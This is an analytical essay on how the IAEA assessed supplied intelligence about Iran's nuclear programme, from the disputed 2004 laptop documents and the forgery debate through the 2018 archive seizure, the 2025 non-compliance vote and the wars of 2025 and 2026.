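The United States obtained the files in mid-2004 and said little about their origin. Broad and Sanger (2005), in *Relying on Computer, U.S. Seeks to Prove Iran's Nuclear Aims*, reported for The New York Times that a source in Iran had handed them over after getting them from a second person, whom the Americans believed to be dead. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group headed by David Albright, published a fuller account in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). Intelligence officials told the institute that German intelligence had recruited an Iranian who passed the records to his wife shortly before his arrest. They said she fled to Turkey and gave the electronic media to American authorities.

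The institute also came to think that "laptop" might refer to how the United States shares sensitive data rather than to what left Iran. If only electronic copies left the country, nobody outside Iran ever had paper originals whose ink and signatures a laboratory could test.

The first public hint came in November 2004, when Colin Powell, then Secretary of State, told reporters he had seen information suggesting that Iran was working on ways to deliver a nuclear warhead. The IAEA then asked for a briefing, according to a press report cited by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2005). Britain, France and Germany had reviewed the material by about the end of 2004. The inspectors had to wait until 18 July 2005, when American officials invited ElBaradei and his colleagues to the US mission in Vienna. The Bush administration had recently tried to remove ElBaradei from his post.

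The Americans showed some of the documents on a screen and laid others on a table. They acknowledged from the start that the documents did not prove Iran had a bomb. The documents covered a "green salt" project to turn uranium into a compound useful for enrichment or for making metal, tests with high explosives, and a redesign of the front section of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload.

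In August and September, before a vote by the Board of Governors, American officials gave a shortened version of the briefing to Ghana's president and to officials from Nigeria, Tunisia, Argentina and Sri Lanka. Iran had not seen the American case, and the inspectors had not finished checking it, when the Board censured Iran on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The resolution cited Iran's record of concealment and its repeated breaches of its obligations. The agency had established those breaches itself in 2003 and 2004, when it found that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments going back decades. The censure therefore did not depend on the laptop documents, although Broad and Sanger thought the American campaign had helped to produce the majority.

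Many officials outside the inner circle of allies remained sceptical because they remembered American intelligence on Iraq. The Washington Times (2005), which presented the files as the centre of the case against Iran, reported that not all of them were considered authentic. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Calls U.S. Data on Iran's Nuclear Aims Unreliable* reported that diplomats in Vienna still found the laptop documents less convincing than a 15-page paper on making bomb components from uranium metal, which inspectors had come across themselves in Tehran in late 2005.

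### Papers the agency could not hand over

ElBaradei told The New York Times in 2005 that due process required the agency to establish whether intelligence was authentic and share it with the accused country, and that this had not happened. It did not happen for more than two years. In August 2007 Iran and the agency agreed a work plan for settling their disputes one by one. By February 2008 they had dealt with six, and the main dispute left was over the laptop documents, which the agency's reports call the "alleged studies".

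Between February and May 2008 the agency at last showed Iran part of the file. According to its May 2008 report, it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no authority to give Iran copies. It had seen other papers without being allowed to keep them, so it could not show those to Iran. They included papers that seemed to connect the uranium project to the missile project. This connection mattered because the two projects together suggested a nuclear weapon, while a uranium project alone might have been an undeclared part of a civil programme and a missile payload alone might have been conventional.

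Iran replied in May with a 117-page submission. It confirmed some names of people, places and organisations, and called the rest of the material forged. The IAEA (2008) reported in September that Iran had concentrated on flaws in the documents' form and format. Iran also complained that it could not prove the documents were fabricated because it had seen electronic versions but received no copies.

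This complaint had some merit. An official who sees a letter on a screen can say whether a name in it is real. With a copy, Iran could also have had its own examiners study the letter, searched its files for the same reference, or shown it to the supposed author. Without one, Iran could say little about a letter beyond how it looked, and the agency then criticized it for commenting on appearance.

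But Iran could have answered much of the substance without copies of the files. They described work by particular engineers at particular workshops, and for years Iran refused the agency's requests to visit the workshops and interview people. If the workshops had never done such work, a visit would have helped to show that.

In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei (2008) called on the states that had supplied the documents to let the agency share them with Iran, and told Iran to explain which information was correct and which it believed to be false. A year later he was still asking the suppliers for the same permission. Between the two requests, according to the International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to ElBaradei that Washington had handed over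 no originals because it had none.

American officials said they had to withhold copies of the documents from Iran to protect their source. That reason was strong in 2005 but seems weaker after early 2008, by which time Iranian officials had seen many of the documents on a screen and could presumably work out which files had leaked. Other people in Iran may still have been at risk. The suppliers may also have feared that Iran would use copies to pick out small errors and ignore the rest.

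### The February 2008 briefing

In February 2008, while the agency was showing the papers to Iran, Olli Heinonen, the head of its safeguards department, also gave member governments a technical briefing on them. He presented an organisational chart of the alleged project and an analysis of the missile payload.

In its analysis, the Secretariat had compared the payload's features with six possible uses: nuclear, chemical, biological, conventional explosive, satellite and electromagnetic pulse. It had worked with experts from member states other than those that supplied the information, and had ruled out the main alternatives to a nuclear use, such as a chemical weapon. In May, Iranian officials agreed that the information, if true, would amount to a programme to develop a nuclear weapon. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether the documents were genuine.

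Bringing in outside experts was a good precaution because it meant the supplier of the documents did not also interpret them. It could not help establish whether the documents were authentic, since a forged drawing can also show a warhead.

An Iranian statement, published by Iran Watch as *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, complained that the United States produced new documents just as the agency was preparing its report to the Board, to keep the matter open indefinitely. It added that members saw "fabricated" slides before the agency had finished its assessment. The United States did gain from the timing, because a file that might have closed in early 2008 stayed open. But the work plan also explains the timing, since Iran and the agency had left the laptop documents until last.

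Press accounts made the briefing sound more dramatic than it was. One used notes from the meeting to report new evidence about the missile, but Arms Control Wonk (2008) pointed out that the same details had been in the newspapers since March 2005. The blog also attached an "echo chamber warning" to the claim that several countries' intelligence agencies had corroborated the documents.

### Why Heinonen and Albright's institute believed the papers

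Heinonen's department based its case mainly on the documents' consistency. They appeared to come from several sources over different periods, contained a great deal of technical detail, and generally agreed with one another. An internal 67-page working paper from 2008 or 2009, which leaked to the press and to Albright's institute, added that the files referred to known Iranian people and institutions and, to some extent, to confirmed purchases. The paper described the new missile payload as "quite likely to be nuclear".

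The institute also reported that nuclear specialists and others who had seen the files had consistently told it, over several years, that the information looked authentic. One intelligence official said the files contained so much experimental data that they would be extremely difficult to fake. American officials had similarly told Broad and Sanger that the papers showed work developing step by step between 2001 and early 2004.

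Albright had been more careful than some of the people who quoted him. In a 2005 letter to The New York Times, he complained that the newspaper kept writing about a nuclear warhead when the files described a re-entry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere. The word "nuclear" did not appear in the files. He wanted readers to ask whether a missile team had acted on its own or Iran's leaders had ordered a weapons programme.

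The volume and detail of the documents are good evidence against a crude forgery. The Niger letters, which the IAEA exposed within hours, were a few badly made pages, whereas a thousand pages of consistent engineering would have taken a team of specialists months to forge. Few forgers have such a team, but some governments do, and several intelligence experts told Broad and Sanger that a sophisticated Western service could in theory have produced the files. The real names in the documents are weak evidence of authenticity, because any competent forger would use them.

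Corroboration from other governments would be stronger, provided it was independent. If one intelligence service passed a report to nine allies and all ten governments sent it to Vienna, the agency would have ten reports from a single source. It could discover this only by asking each government where its information came from, which is the question governments are least willing to answer. The blog's warning about an echo chamber referred to this danger.

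### The missing seals and the letter without notes

Gareth Porter, an American investigative journalist, made the fullest public case that the documents were forged. His articles argue for one side, but one of them includes an interview with a senior IAEA official who conceded several points. Porter wrote it for Inter Press Service, and Common Dreams also published it as *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009).

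Soltanieh told Porter that none of the supposedly top-secret papers had a security marking, and that letters from defence ministry officials had no government seal. He had pointed this out to the agency in Tehran in spring 2008 and many times at Board meetings. The IAEA official confirmed that the markings were missing but said, "It's not a killer argument." The suppliers might have removed them before passing the papers on. The agency did not know whether the originals had been marked, which suggests that it had not asked.

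Porter contrasts this with the agency's check of the Niger letters against genuine correspondence. But Niger's government had every reason to help with that check. Only Iran, the accused state, had genuine correspondence to compare with the laptop documents, and the agency could hardly have relied on samples that Iran chose. The missing markings are a fair reason to doubt the laptop letters, although a careful forger would probably have remembered to add a stamp. They have little bearing on the engineering reports, which made up a substantial part of the file.

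The second argument is about a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan, a private Iranian company that other papers in the file link to the green salt project. The letter itself has nothing to do with green salt, but the copy that an unnamed government gave the agency had handwritten notes mentioning people who appear elsewhere in the laptop documents. Iran produced what it called the original, which had no notes. According to Soltanieh, the inspectors who saw it in Tehran in January 2008 accepted it as authentic.

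The agency reported in August 2009 that the existence of the original demonstrated a direct link between the documentation and Iran. The file did contain a genuine letter from an Iranian firm, so whoever compiled the file had access to Iranian papers. But the original does not show who wrote the incriminating handwritten notes. The IAEA official offered Porter two possible explanations for their absence from the original: the Iranians might have whited them out, or there might have been two originals, one kept by the sender. Someone could also have taken a real letter and added the notes. Asking the engineering firm might have helped, but the official gave Porter no sign that the agency had done so. In a 2008 Common Dreams article, Porter had described Kimia Maadan as the centre of a struggle inside the agency.

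Porter's third argument, made in Global Issues' *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010), was that the drawings showed a nose section Iran was already replacing. The article drew on a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The missile that Iran tested in August 2004 did have a new shape. If engineers designing a warhead would have known about the change, the drawings look like the work of outsiders. But the papers date mostly from 2002 and 2003, before the new shape had flown, and a secret project may well have worked from the existing missile.

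Porter also cites a 2006 Washington Post story in which simulations at the Sandia laboratory showed that none of the plans for the nose section would have worked. This is weak evidence for either side, because engineers at an early stage produce designs that fail, and a forger might do the same to avoid teaching Iran anything.

Porter argues in his 2014 book *Manufactured Crisis* that Israeli intelligence forged the papers and passed them on through the Mujahedin-e Khalq, the exiled Iranian opposition group. His main witness is Karsten Voigt, a retired German official, who told him that German intelligence officers had described their source as a doubtful member of that group. American officials had told Broad and Sanger in 2005 that the files did not come from any Iranian resistance group, and a spokesman for the opposition denied being the source, according to the NZ Herald. All these people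 had reasons to give the accounts they did. Israel did supply the agency with other papers on Iran, as ElBaradei wrote in his memoirs, and it had a motive to make the case against Iran look stronger. But that motive and a second-hand account of one source's identity are far from enough to show that Israel wrote the thousand pages.

### From ElBaradei's caution to Amano's report

By 2009 the quarrel inside the agency was over whether ElBaradei should release everything his staff had written about weapons work, as some member states wanted. Newspapers carried stories that he was hiding evidence. The Mail & Guardian reported that he came under intense pressure before his August report, and that the agency issued a rare public rebuke over the leaks.

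In September 2009 ElBaradei told the Board that it already had all the information the agency had critically assessed (*Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, 2009). He called the allegations "politically motivated and totally baseless" and said that such attempts to influence the Secretariat violated the article of the Statute that protects its independence. He named no government. Ten days later the Associated Press published extracts from the internal working paper. According to Albright's institute, the paper concluded that Iran had enough information to design and build a workable nuclear device. The institute warned that the paper was a draft by unknown authors and could be revised.

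ElBaradei left office at the end of November 2009, and his successor, Amano, published the material in November 2011. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011) includes a long annex on Iran's possible weapons work. The agency judged the information behind the annex to be "overall, credible" and concluded that Iran had run a structured programme until the end of 2003 and that some activities might still be continuing.

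Critics pointed to the change of Director General. An American diplomatic cable of October 2009, which WikiLeaks later released, reported that Amano had placed himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on key decisions, including the handling of Iran's alleged weapons programme. This is some of the best public evidence that a state supplying intelligence could influence the agency's verdict. But it records what American diplomats told Washington about a newly elected official who needed American support. The working paper also shows that some staff had reached firm conclusions while ElBaradei was still in charge. Amano probably changed how much the agency published, and how boldly, more than he changed what its analysts believed. The published report did not repeat the draft's claim that Iran could build a workable device.

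The 2011 annex answered some of Porter's complaints. The agency said that it had met the supplying state several times, questioned it about its forensic tests and asked for more about the underlying sources. It considered the documents too extensive and complex to be a likely forgery. More than ten other member states had provided information, including travel and financial records, and the agency had its own satellite images and interviews. It had also spoken to a foreign explosives expert who had worked in Iran between about 1996 and 2002. The agency was no longer relying on one file, though it still depended partly on the supplier's tests to judge whether that file was authentic. It again described the documents that established the link between the uranium and missile projects as papers it had been "shown".

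Robert Kelley, an American nuclear engineer and former senior IAEA inspector, was not persuaded by the report. He told Seymour Hersh of The New Yorker in November 2011 that he found very little new in it, and that hundreds of pages seemed to come from one laptop whose provenance nobody could establish. The annex partly supports him, since it attributes most of the details of the alleged programme to the laptop documents. His criticism is less convincing where the evidence came from other governments and the agency's own work. Heinonen, who had by then left the agency, found the report troubling but acknowledged that gaps remained in the agency's knowledge.

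The annex also describes inspectors failing without a precise tip. After one member state alleged that Iran was testing explosives at Parchin, a large military complex, inspectors visited twice in 2005. They used satellite images to choose where to look, found nothing relevant, and later concluded that they had not gone to the right building. Member states later told the agency about a large explosives chamber elsewhere on the site. When inspectors asked to see it in 2012, Iran already had reason to expect them.

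### The CIA's flawed designs

In January 2015 an American court convicted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer, of leaking details of a secret operation to the journalist James Risen, who had described it in his 2006 book *State of War*. Evidence at the trial confirmed and added to his account of how the CIA used a Russian scientist in 2000 to deliver deliberately flawed designs for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's mission in Vienna. The CIA wanted Iranian engineers to waste time on a design that would not work.

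Bloomberg reported in February that the IAEA would probably review its intelligence on Iran as a result, citing two unnamed Western diplomats. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the agency, told Bloomberg that the story raised the possibility of hostile intelligence services planting evidence in Iran for the inspectors to find. The agency's final assessment, published that December, does not mention the operation.

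The operation does not show that the laptop documents were false, because it involved a design sent into Iran, whereas most of the laptop documents purported to be Iranian work on an Iranian missile. But it complicates the question of authenticity, which both sides had treated as a choice between an Iranian document and a forgery. An inspector could find a paper in an Iranian office and confirm that Iranians had held it for years, yet the paper could still have been written in the United States. To learn its origin, the inspector would need the CIA to admit what it had done or somebody to leak it, as happened here.

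### What the 2015 assessment concluded

On 14 July 2015, the day of the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA signed a road map for settling the remaining questions by the end of the year. Iran gave written explanations in August, the agency replied with questions in September, and experts from both sides met in Tehran. The IAEA issued its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) on 2 December.

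The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device, as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and in a scattered way afterwards. These activities had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such activities after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the work.

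The IAEA's 2015 assessment was milder than its 2011 report, which had warned that some work might still be going on, and it suited the governments that had just signed the deal, including the United States. But it rejected Iran's denial that it had ever had a coordinated weapons effort. American intelligence had publicly judged since late 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. A government forging evidence to make Iran look dangerous would have gained little by announcing that the programme had stopped.

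The assessment covered twelve subjects. For the most important ones, it shows fairly clearly which conclusions relied on intelligence supplied to the agency and which the agency could test.

| Subject | Source of the allegation | What the agency could check | Finding in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation of the work | Mostly member states | Iran confirmed much of the detail about the organisations but denied a weapons programme | A structure suitable for coordinating weapons-related work existed before the end of 2003 |
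| Uranium supply, including green salt | Laptop documents and other member-state information | Visit to a mine; stocktake of uranium metal | No undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had declared late; flawed green salt design |
| Detonators and explosives | Laptop documents and other member-state information | Iran acknowledged developing the technology, for other purposes | Relevant to a weapon, with some other uses |
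| Building at Parchin | Member states | Satellite images, samples, one visit | Evidence did not support Iran's account of the building; no chamber inside by then |
| Computer modelling | Member states | Similar published work by Iranian scientists | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, incompletely |
| Missile payload | Laptop documents | Two workshops | The workshops exist and match the description |
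| Firing system for the payload | Laptop documents | Nothing new since 2011 | None |
| Preparations for a test | Laptop documents and a member state | Nothing new since 2011 | None |

Where the agency had only the laptop documents, it reported only what they contained. The missile payload is the partial exception. Iran showed videos of three workshops named in the documents and allowed a visit to the two still operating, where the equipment and capabilities matched the description. This match is better evidence of authenticity than a real name, because a forger would have needed to know what was inside the workshops, but it does not show what they had made twelve years earlier.

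The agency's strongest findings came from Iran's own answers. Iran acknowledged that it had developed a type of fast detonator and said it had wanted to prevent accidents with explosives. It gave the agency a list of five accidents, but they did not fit the dates or the detonator programme. The agency also found that Iranian scientific publications used similar wording and parameters to the modelling studies that member states had supplied. The most likely reason is that the same scientists produced both, although someone inventing the studies could have copied the publications.

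The green salt finding is the critics' best evidence. The agency judged the process design in the documents to be technically flawed and of low quality compared with what Iran already had in its declared programme. It did not explain why Iran would design a worse process. The design might have come from a small contractor kept away from the main programme, or from a forger with limited knowledge.

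The agency's own methods could not verify some of the intelligence it received. Member states said the weapons programme had kilograms of natural uranium metal available but had not used them. In August 2011 inspectors measured the metal and waste at a Tehran laboratory and found 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. The agency re-evaluated the figures in 2014 and decided that the amount involved was within the uncertainty of its accounts and measurements. It could therefore neither confirm nor rule out the member states' claim, and the same would apply to any similar amount in the future.

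At Parchin the agency could use its own evidence, but that evidence came late. Satellite images showed Iran shrouding the building, changing its walls and roof, demolishing others nearby and scraping the ground after the agency asked for access in 2012. When Amano went inside in September 2015, he saw no chamber. Samples did not support Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals for explosives there, and the two particles of processed natural uranium they contained were too few to prove anything. The assessment stated that Iran's work on the site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

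*IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (World Nuclear News, 2015) reported that the Board adopted a resolution on the assessment on 15 December 2015 and ended its consideration of the matter. The matter stayed closed until Israel seized an archive of Iranian weapons papers in 2018. The agency had never explicitly said that the laptop documents were authentic. In 2011 it found them credible as part of a larger body of information, and in 2015 it based its conclusions as far as it could on what Iran had admitted and what inspectors had seen. By then Iran had still not received copies of the full file.

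## Iran since 2018: the seized archive, the wars and the loss of access

On the night of 31 January 2018, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into a warehouse in the Shorabad district of Tehran. They spent six and a half hours cutting open safes and left with 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, which held another 55,000 files. This account comes from *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), a monograph by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. According to FDD, Iran had brought its nuclear papers to the warehouse from around the country after the 2015 nuclear deal. Israeli officials estimated that the agents took between 20 and 50 per cent of the archive.

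Nobody has publicly established how the laptop documents left Iran, but Israel took credit for seizing the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented it at a press conference on 30 April 2018 (Ynet). Israel seems to have given the files to the IAEA soon afterwards, because The National Interest's *Iran's Nuclear Archives Must Not Be Ignored*, published in March 2019, dates the handover to ten months earlier. In April 2019 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported only that Israel had shared "some or all" of the material. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the agency has the whole archive, which presumably means everything Israel took.

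### Israeli pressure and the first visit

Netanyahu wanted the IAEA to reopen its investigation of Iran. Bloomberg's *Iran Monitors Need Time to Assess Stolen Israeli Nuclear Cache* reported that Yukiya Amano, still Director General, said inspectors first had to check whether the seized material was authentic, which would take time. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, about five kilometres from the first. He said Iran had removed 15 kilograms of radioactive material from it the month before.

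Amano replied on 2 October in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, which did not mention Israel. He said that the agency "does not take any information at face value" and sends inspectors only when needed. Israeli officials complained to Brian Hook, the American envoy for Iran, that the agency was stalling, and the United States promised to press it, according to Axios' *U.S. promises Israel it will press nuclear watchdog on Iran atomic archive* (2018). FDD suggested that the agency's leaders were reluctant to find anything that might endanger the 2015 deal.

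Inspectors had already taken samples at Turquzabad, in February 2019, when The National Interest complained that the archive had led to no inspections. The visit became public in early April. Israel had influenced which case the agency opened but could not make the agency move as fast as Israel wanted.

Inspectors may have lost some evidence because of the delay. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), commercial satellite images showed scraping and landscaping at the site from early November 2018. But Netanyahu said Iran had begun clearing the warehouse before his speech, so even a quick visit in October would have been late. By naming the site publicly at the United Nations, he also told Iran exactly where inspectors would want to go.

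### Uranium at three of the four sites

In 2019, after evaluating all its information, the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear work. Its questions eventually covered four places. Israel had pointed to a warehouse at Turquzabad, but sources differ on how this relates to the archive. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs, 2020) traces the request to visit Turquzabad to the archive, while FDD treats the warehouse as a separate Israeli discovery.

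| Site | What the agency thinks it was | Inspectors' visit | Uranium in the samples | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | A store for nuclear material or contaminated equipment | February 2019 | Several kinds of particle, some of them low-enriched | Ordinary warehouses; sabotage |
| Varamin | A pilot plant for processing uranium, 1999 to 2003 | August 2020 | Particles consistent with uranium conversion | Sodium sulphate extraction; sabotage |
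| "Marivan" | A site for explosive tests | August 2020 | Particles, including depleted uranium | A former mine used for defusing old munitions |
| Lavisan-Shian | Work on uranium metal for a neutron source, which starts a bomb's chain reaction | 2004 | No useful samples from the levelled ground | The city needed the land for a road |

Inspectors found man-made uranium at all three undeclared places in Iran where sampling was still worthwhile. In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, by contrast, governments' tips had led inspectors to almost nothing. The Iranian results are the best confirmation so far that the intelligence supplied about Iran was sound, because inspectors collected the swipe samples themselves and could identify uranium particles without Israel's documents.

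The samples confirm less about what Iranians did at these places. For example, the agency believes that Iran ran explosive tests at "Marivan" to prepare for using neutron detectors, but uranium particles cannot show this. In its reply, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran objected that the agency was relying on Israeli-supplied photographs of alleged detectors, and called the photographs' authenticity highly questionable.

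Iran mainly attributes the uranium particles found at Turquzabad and Varamin to sabotage. This is possible, since Israeli agents had spent most of a night inside a warehouse nearby. But a saboteur would have had to spread several different kinds of uranium at Turquzabad, including, according to Iran's own summary of the agency's case, particles with the same signature as some from a Tehran laboratory. A saboteur would also have had to leave traces of uranium conversion at Varamin, where most of the buildings were demolished in 2004. Iran could support its account by showing inspectors what remains of the Turquzabad containers, which it says it dismantled on the spot. In August 2023 it promised information on their whereabouts, but by February 2025 it had not supplied any.

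Some of the Turquzabad particles contain uranium-236, an isotope that forms when uranium has been in a reactor. The agency thinks containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad, but the work it believes took place at Varamin does not explain those particles. It has not established where they came from.

Asking for access also gave Iran notice. Albright and colleagues report that Iran razed buildings at "Marivan" after the agency first asked to go there in 2019, and later demolished a control bunker that inspectors had not been able to enter. Iran says scavengers took the buildings apart for their iron. In early 2020 Rafael Grossi, Director General since December 2019, publicly called for prompt access to the places the agency had specified, and inspectors gained access that August. The visits relied on the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying provisionally. Iran stopped doing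 so on 23 February 2021, and inspectors lost the procedure they had used to check these tips.

### What the archive settled about the laptop documents

The archive covers the weapons project that Iranians called the Amad Plan, which the laptop documents also describe. FDD reports that by 2003 Iran had designed a weapon and planned to make five warheads. In a memo from that year, an official explained that the work would be split into overt and covert parts without losing staff. Harvard scholars who had limited access to the files concluded in April 2019 that the IAEA's 2015 assessment, which found only feasibility studies and some relevant skills, "was not correct".

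If the archive is genuine, the claim that Iran never had such a project is untenable, and the laptop documents are much less likely to be wholesale forgeries. American and British intelligence officials consider the archive genuine. But Gareth Porter, the journalist who made the fullest case for forgery, accused Israel of writing the laptop documents. Israel also supplied the archive, so a sceptic could extend the accusation to the new files. The uranium particles are stronger evidence against that accusation than another intelligence service's opinion, because forging documents about a plant would not put uranium there.

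The new evidence only partly supports the group of laptop documents about green salt, a uranium compound. In 2015 the agency saw no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle in Iran beyond what Iran had belatedly declared. It now believes that Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant that processed ore and made green salt on a laboratory scale. Iran therefore probably did have a secret project of the general kind the documents described. The particular design in them remains suspect because the agency judged it technically poor. If anything, it is harder to see why Iranian engineers would have drawn it if they had a working pilot plant.

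New measurements also strengthened an allegation about uranium metal. In 2014 the agency had decided that a shortfall at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran was within the uncertainty of its accounts. Iran later dissolved the material at another plant, and the agency verified the operation in March 2022. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. In May 2024 the agency told Iran that measurement errors could not explain the missing amount. A year later it linked the gap to about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal, some of which it believes Iran used at Lavisan-Shian. Iran rejected the calculation and noted that the material had been under the agency's seal since 2003. That only partly answers the allegation, because metal from experiments in the 1990s could have left the laboratory before inspectors sealed the rest.

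The archive does not settle whether each laptop document is authentic. That would require finding a matching copy among the seized files, and the IAEA does not seem to have published such a comparison. For instance, nobody has publicly explained who added the handwritten notes to the engineering firm's letter of May 2003.

### The May 2025 report and the Board's vote

The Board had disagreed about the Turquzabad samples from the start. At a special meeting on 7 November 2019, Western governments backed the Secretariat's demand for an urgent explanation, China asked the Secretariat to be impartial, and Russia saw no reason for haste. Hibbs thinks Russia shared interests with Iran, including reactor projects, and had long objected to how the agency uses intelligence.

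On 21 November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of Iran's undeclared material by spring 2025 (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, 2025). Iran says that the United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the request. These governments influenced the report's timing openly, through the Board, where other members could have outvoted them.

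Grossi delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and "Marivan" had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. It found no credible indications that such a programme was still under way. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also says the assessment gives clear evidence of past violations but none of a current secret programme.

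Albright and colleagues, who are critical of Iran, thought the agency had been too timid. It had discussed four sites in detail, although the archive described roughly 15 other major ones, and it had not used the name Amad. These omissions are some evidence of independence, because an agency that was simply passing on Israel's case would be unlikely to have left out most of it. The agency also had its own samples from three of the four sites.

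Iran replied on 3 June that the whole assessment depended on "fabricated data" from Israel. This is wrong about the particles, but many of the details about equipment and experiments probably did come from supplied documents. Iran also argued that the Board had closed the matter in December 2015, but inspectors found the particles later, so the Board could not have settled questions about them. Iran's better complaint was that several allegations were new to it, such as one about cylinders of uranium gas at Varamin. If so, the agency had repeated its mistake with the laptop documents, when it expected answers about evidence that Iran had not properly seen.

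On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). The Board based the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israeli intelligence had prompted some of the questions that Iran did not answer, but the agency's own samples gave it sufficient grounds to ask the most important one, where the uranium came from.

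### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Israel attacked Iran the next day. The IAEA (2026) dates the Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities to 13–24 June and the American attack on three of them to 22 June. On 11 September 2026 an Iranian foreign ministry spokesman accused Grossi of turning the agency into a link in a chain connecting technical reporting with war, according to RIA Novosti's *В МИД Ирана рассказали, во что Гросси превратил МАГАТЭ* (2026).

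Israel attacked one day after the vote, but that timing is weak evidence that the report caused the attack. A campaign against several defended sites takes far longer than a day to prepare, and UN Geneva's article on the vote already referred to an impending Israeli attack. The vote probably made the strikes easier to justify. The agency had reported no credible sign of a current weapons programme, so citing it as proof that Iran was building a bomb in 2025 would have misused its work. An inspectorate cannot control what governments do with its findings, though the inspected state may blame it anyway.

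On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war with attacks that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA stopped all field work in Iran that month because of the conflict (IAEA 2026).

### The charge that the agency informs Iran's enemies

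Iran also accuses the agency of passing information to Israel. In June 2025 it announced that its intelligence service had obtained many secret Israeli documents. Sources told the semi-official Fars news agency that the documents showed complete coordination between the IAEA and Israel, and that Israel had secretly received Iran's confidential correspondence with the agency.

The first papers Iran released do not show this. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* describes them as mostly correspondence of Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA, including emails about an academic panel in November 2020. None appeared to deal directly with Grossi. Ynet is an Israeli outlet, but Iran had a strong incentive to publish its most damaging document first. Shafaq News' *Iran publishes “Classified Files” on Israeli nuclear program* describes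 a later release, which reportedly concerned Israel's own weapons work and the people involved.

Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated the accusation in November 2026. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi had become "one of our enemies and one of their followers" and was passing them information, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The article mentions no document or example to support this, and the IAEA did not immediately respond.

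The agency's general position, which Amano set out in 2018, is that its verification work must be impartial and that it does not publicly discuss information from third parties. It has also accused Iran in return. Albright and colleagues write that the agency reported in May 2025 that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. In its reply of 3 June, Iran denounced what seems to be this passage as slander. Neither side has published its proof, but the agency's accusation is more specific and appeared in a formal report to governments that could ask for the evidence.

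Iran's adversaries legally receive information about its nuclear programme from the agency, which circulates its reports on Iran to member states, including the United States and Israel. Journalists sometimes see the reports the same day, as they did in May 2025 and November 2026. The reports give figures for Iran's enriched uranium and describe the agency's access to Iranian plants. A government choosing targets might find them useful, but it would need much more detail than they contain.

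Nobody has shown that Grossi or his staff secretly passed on anything more, so Eslami's charge remains an allegation. The eavesdropping on UNSCOM in Iraq is a reason to take the charge seriously, but American government employees and documents revealed that case, and no comparable witness has come forward about Iran.

### What inspectors can no longer check

According to figures Iran took from the agency's annual report, the agency still carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024, more than nine a week. Inspectors spent 1,260 working days in the country, about two-thirds of the total for the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. For that year the agency could conclude that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use.

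Access was shrinking before the strikes. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors, as its safeguards agreement allows, and the agency reported that this seriously affected its work at the enrichment plants. Iran replied that 125 inspectors still worked on Iran and that it could not be expected to trust people from the three European states that had acted against it on the Board.

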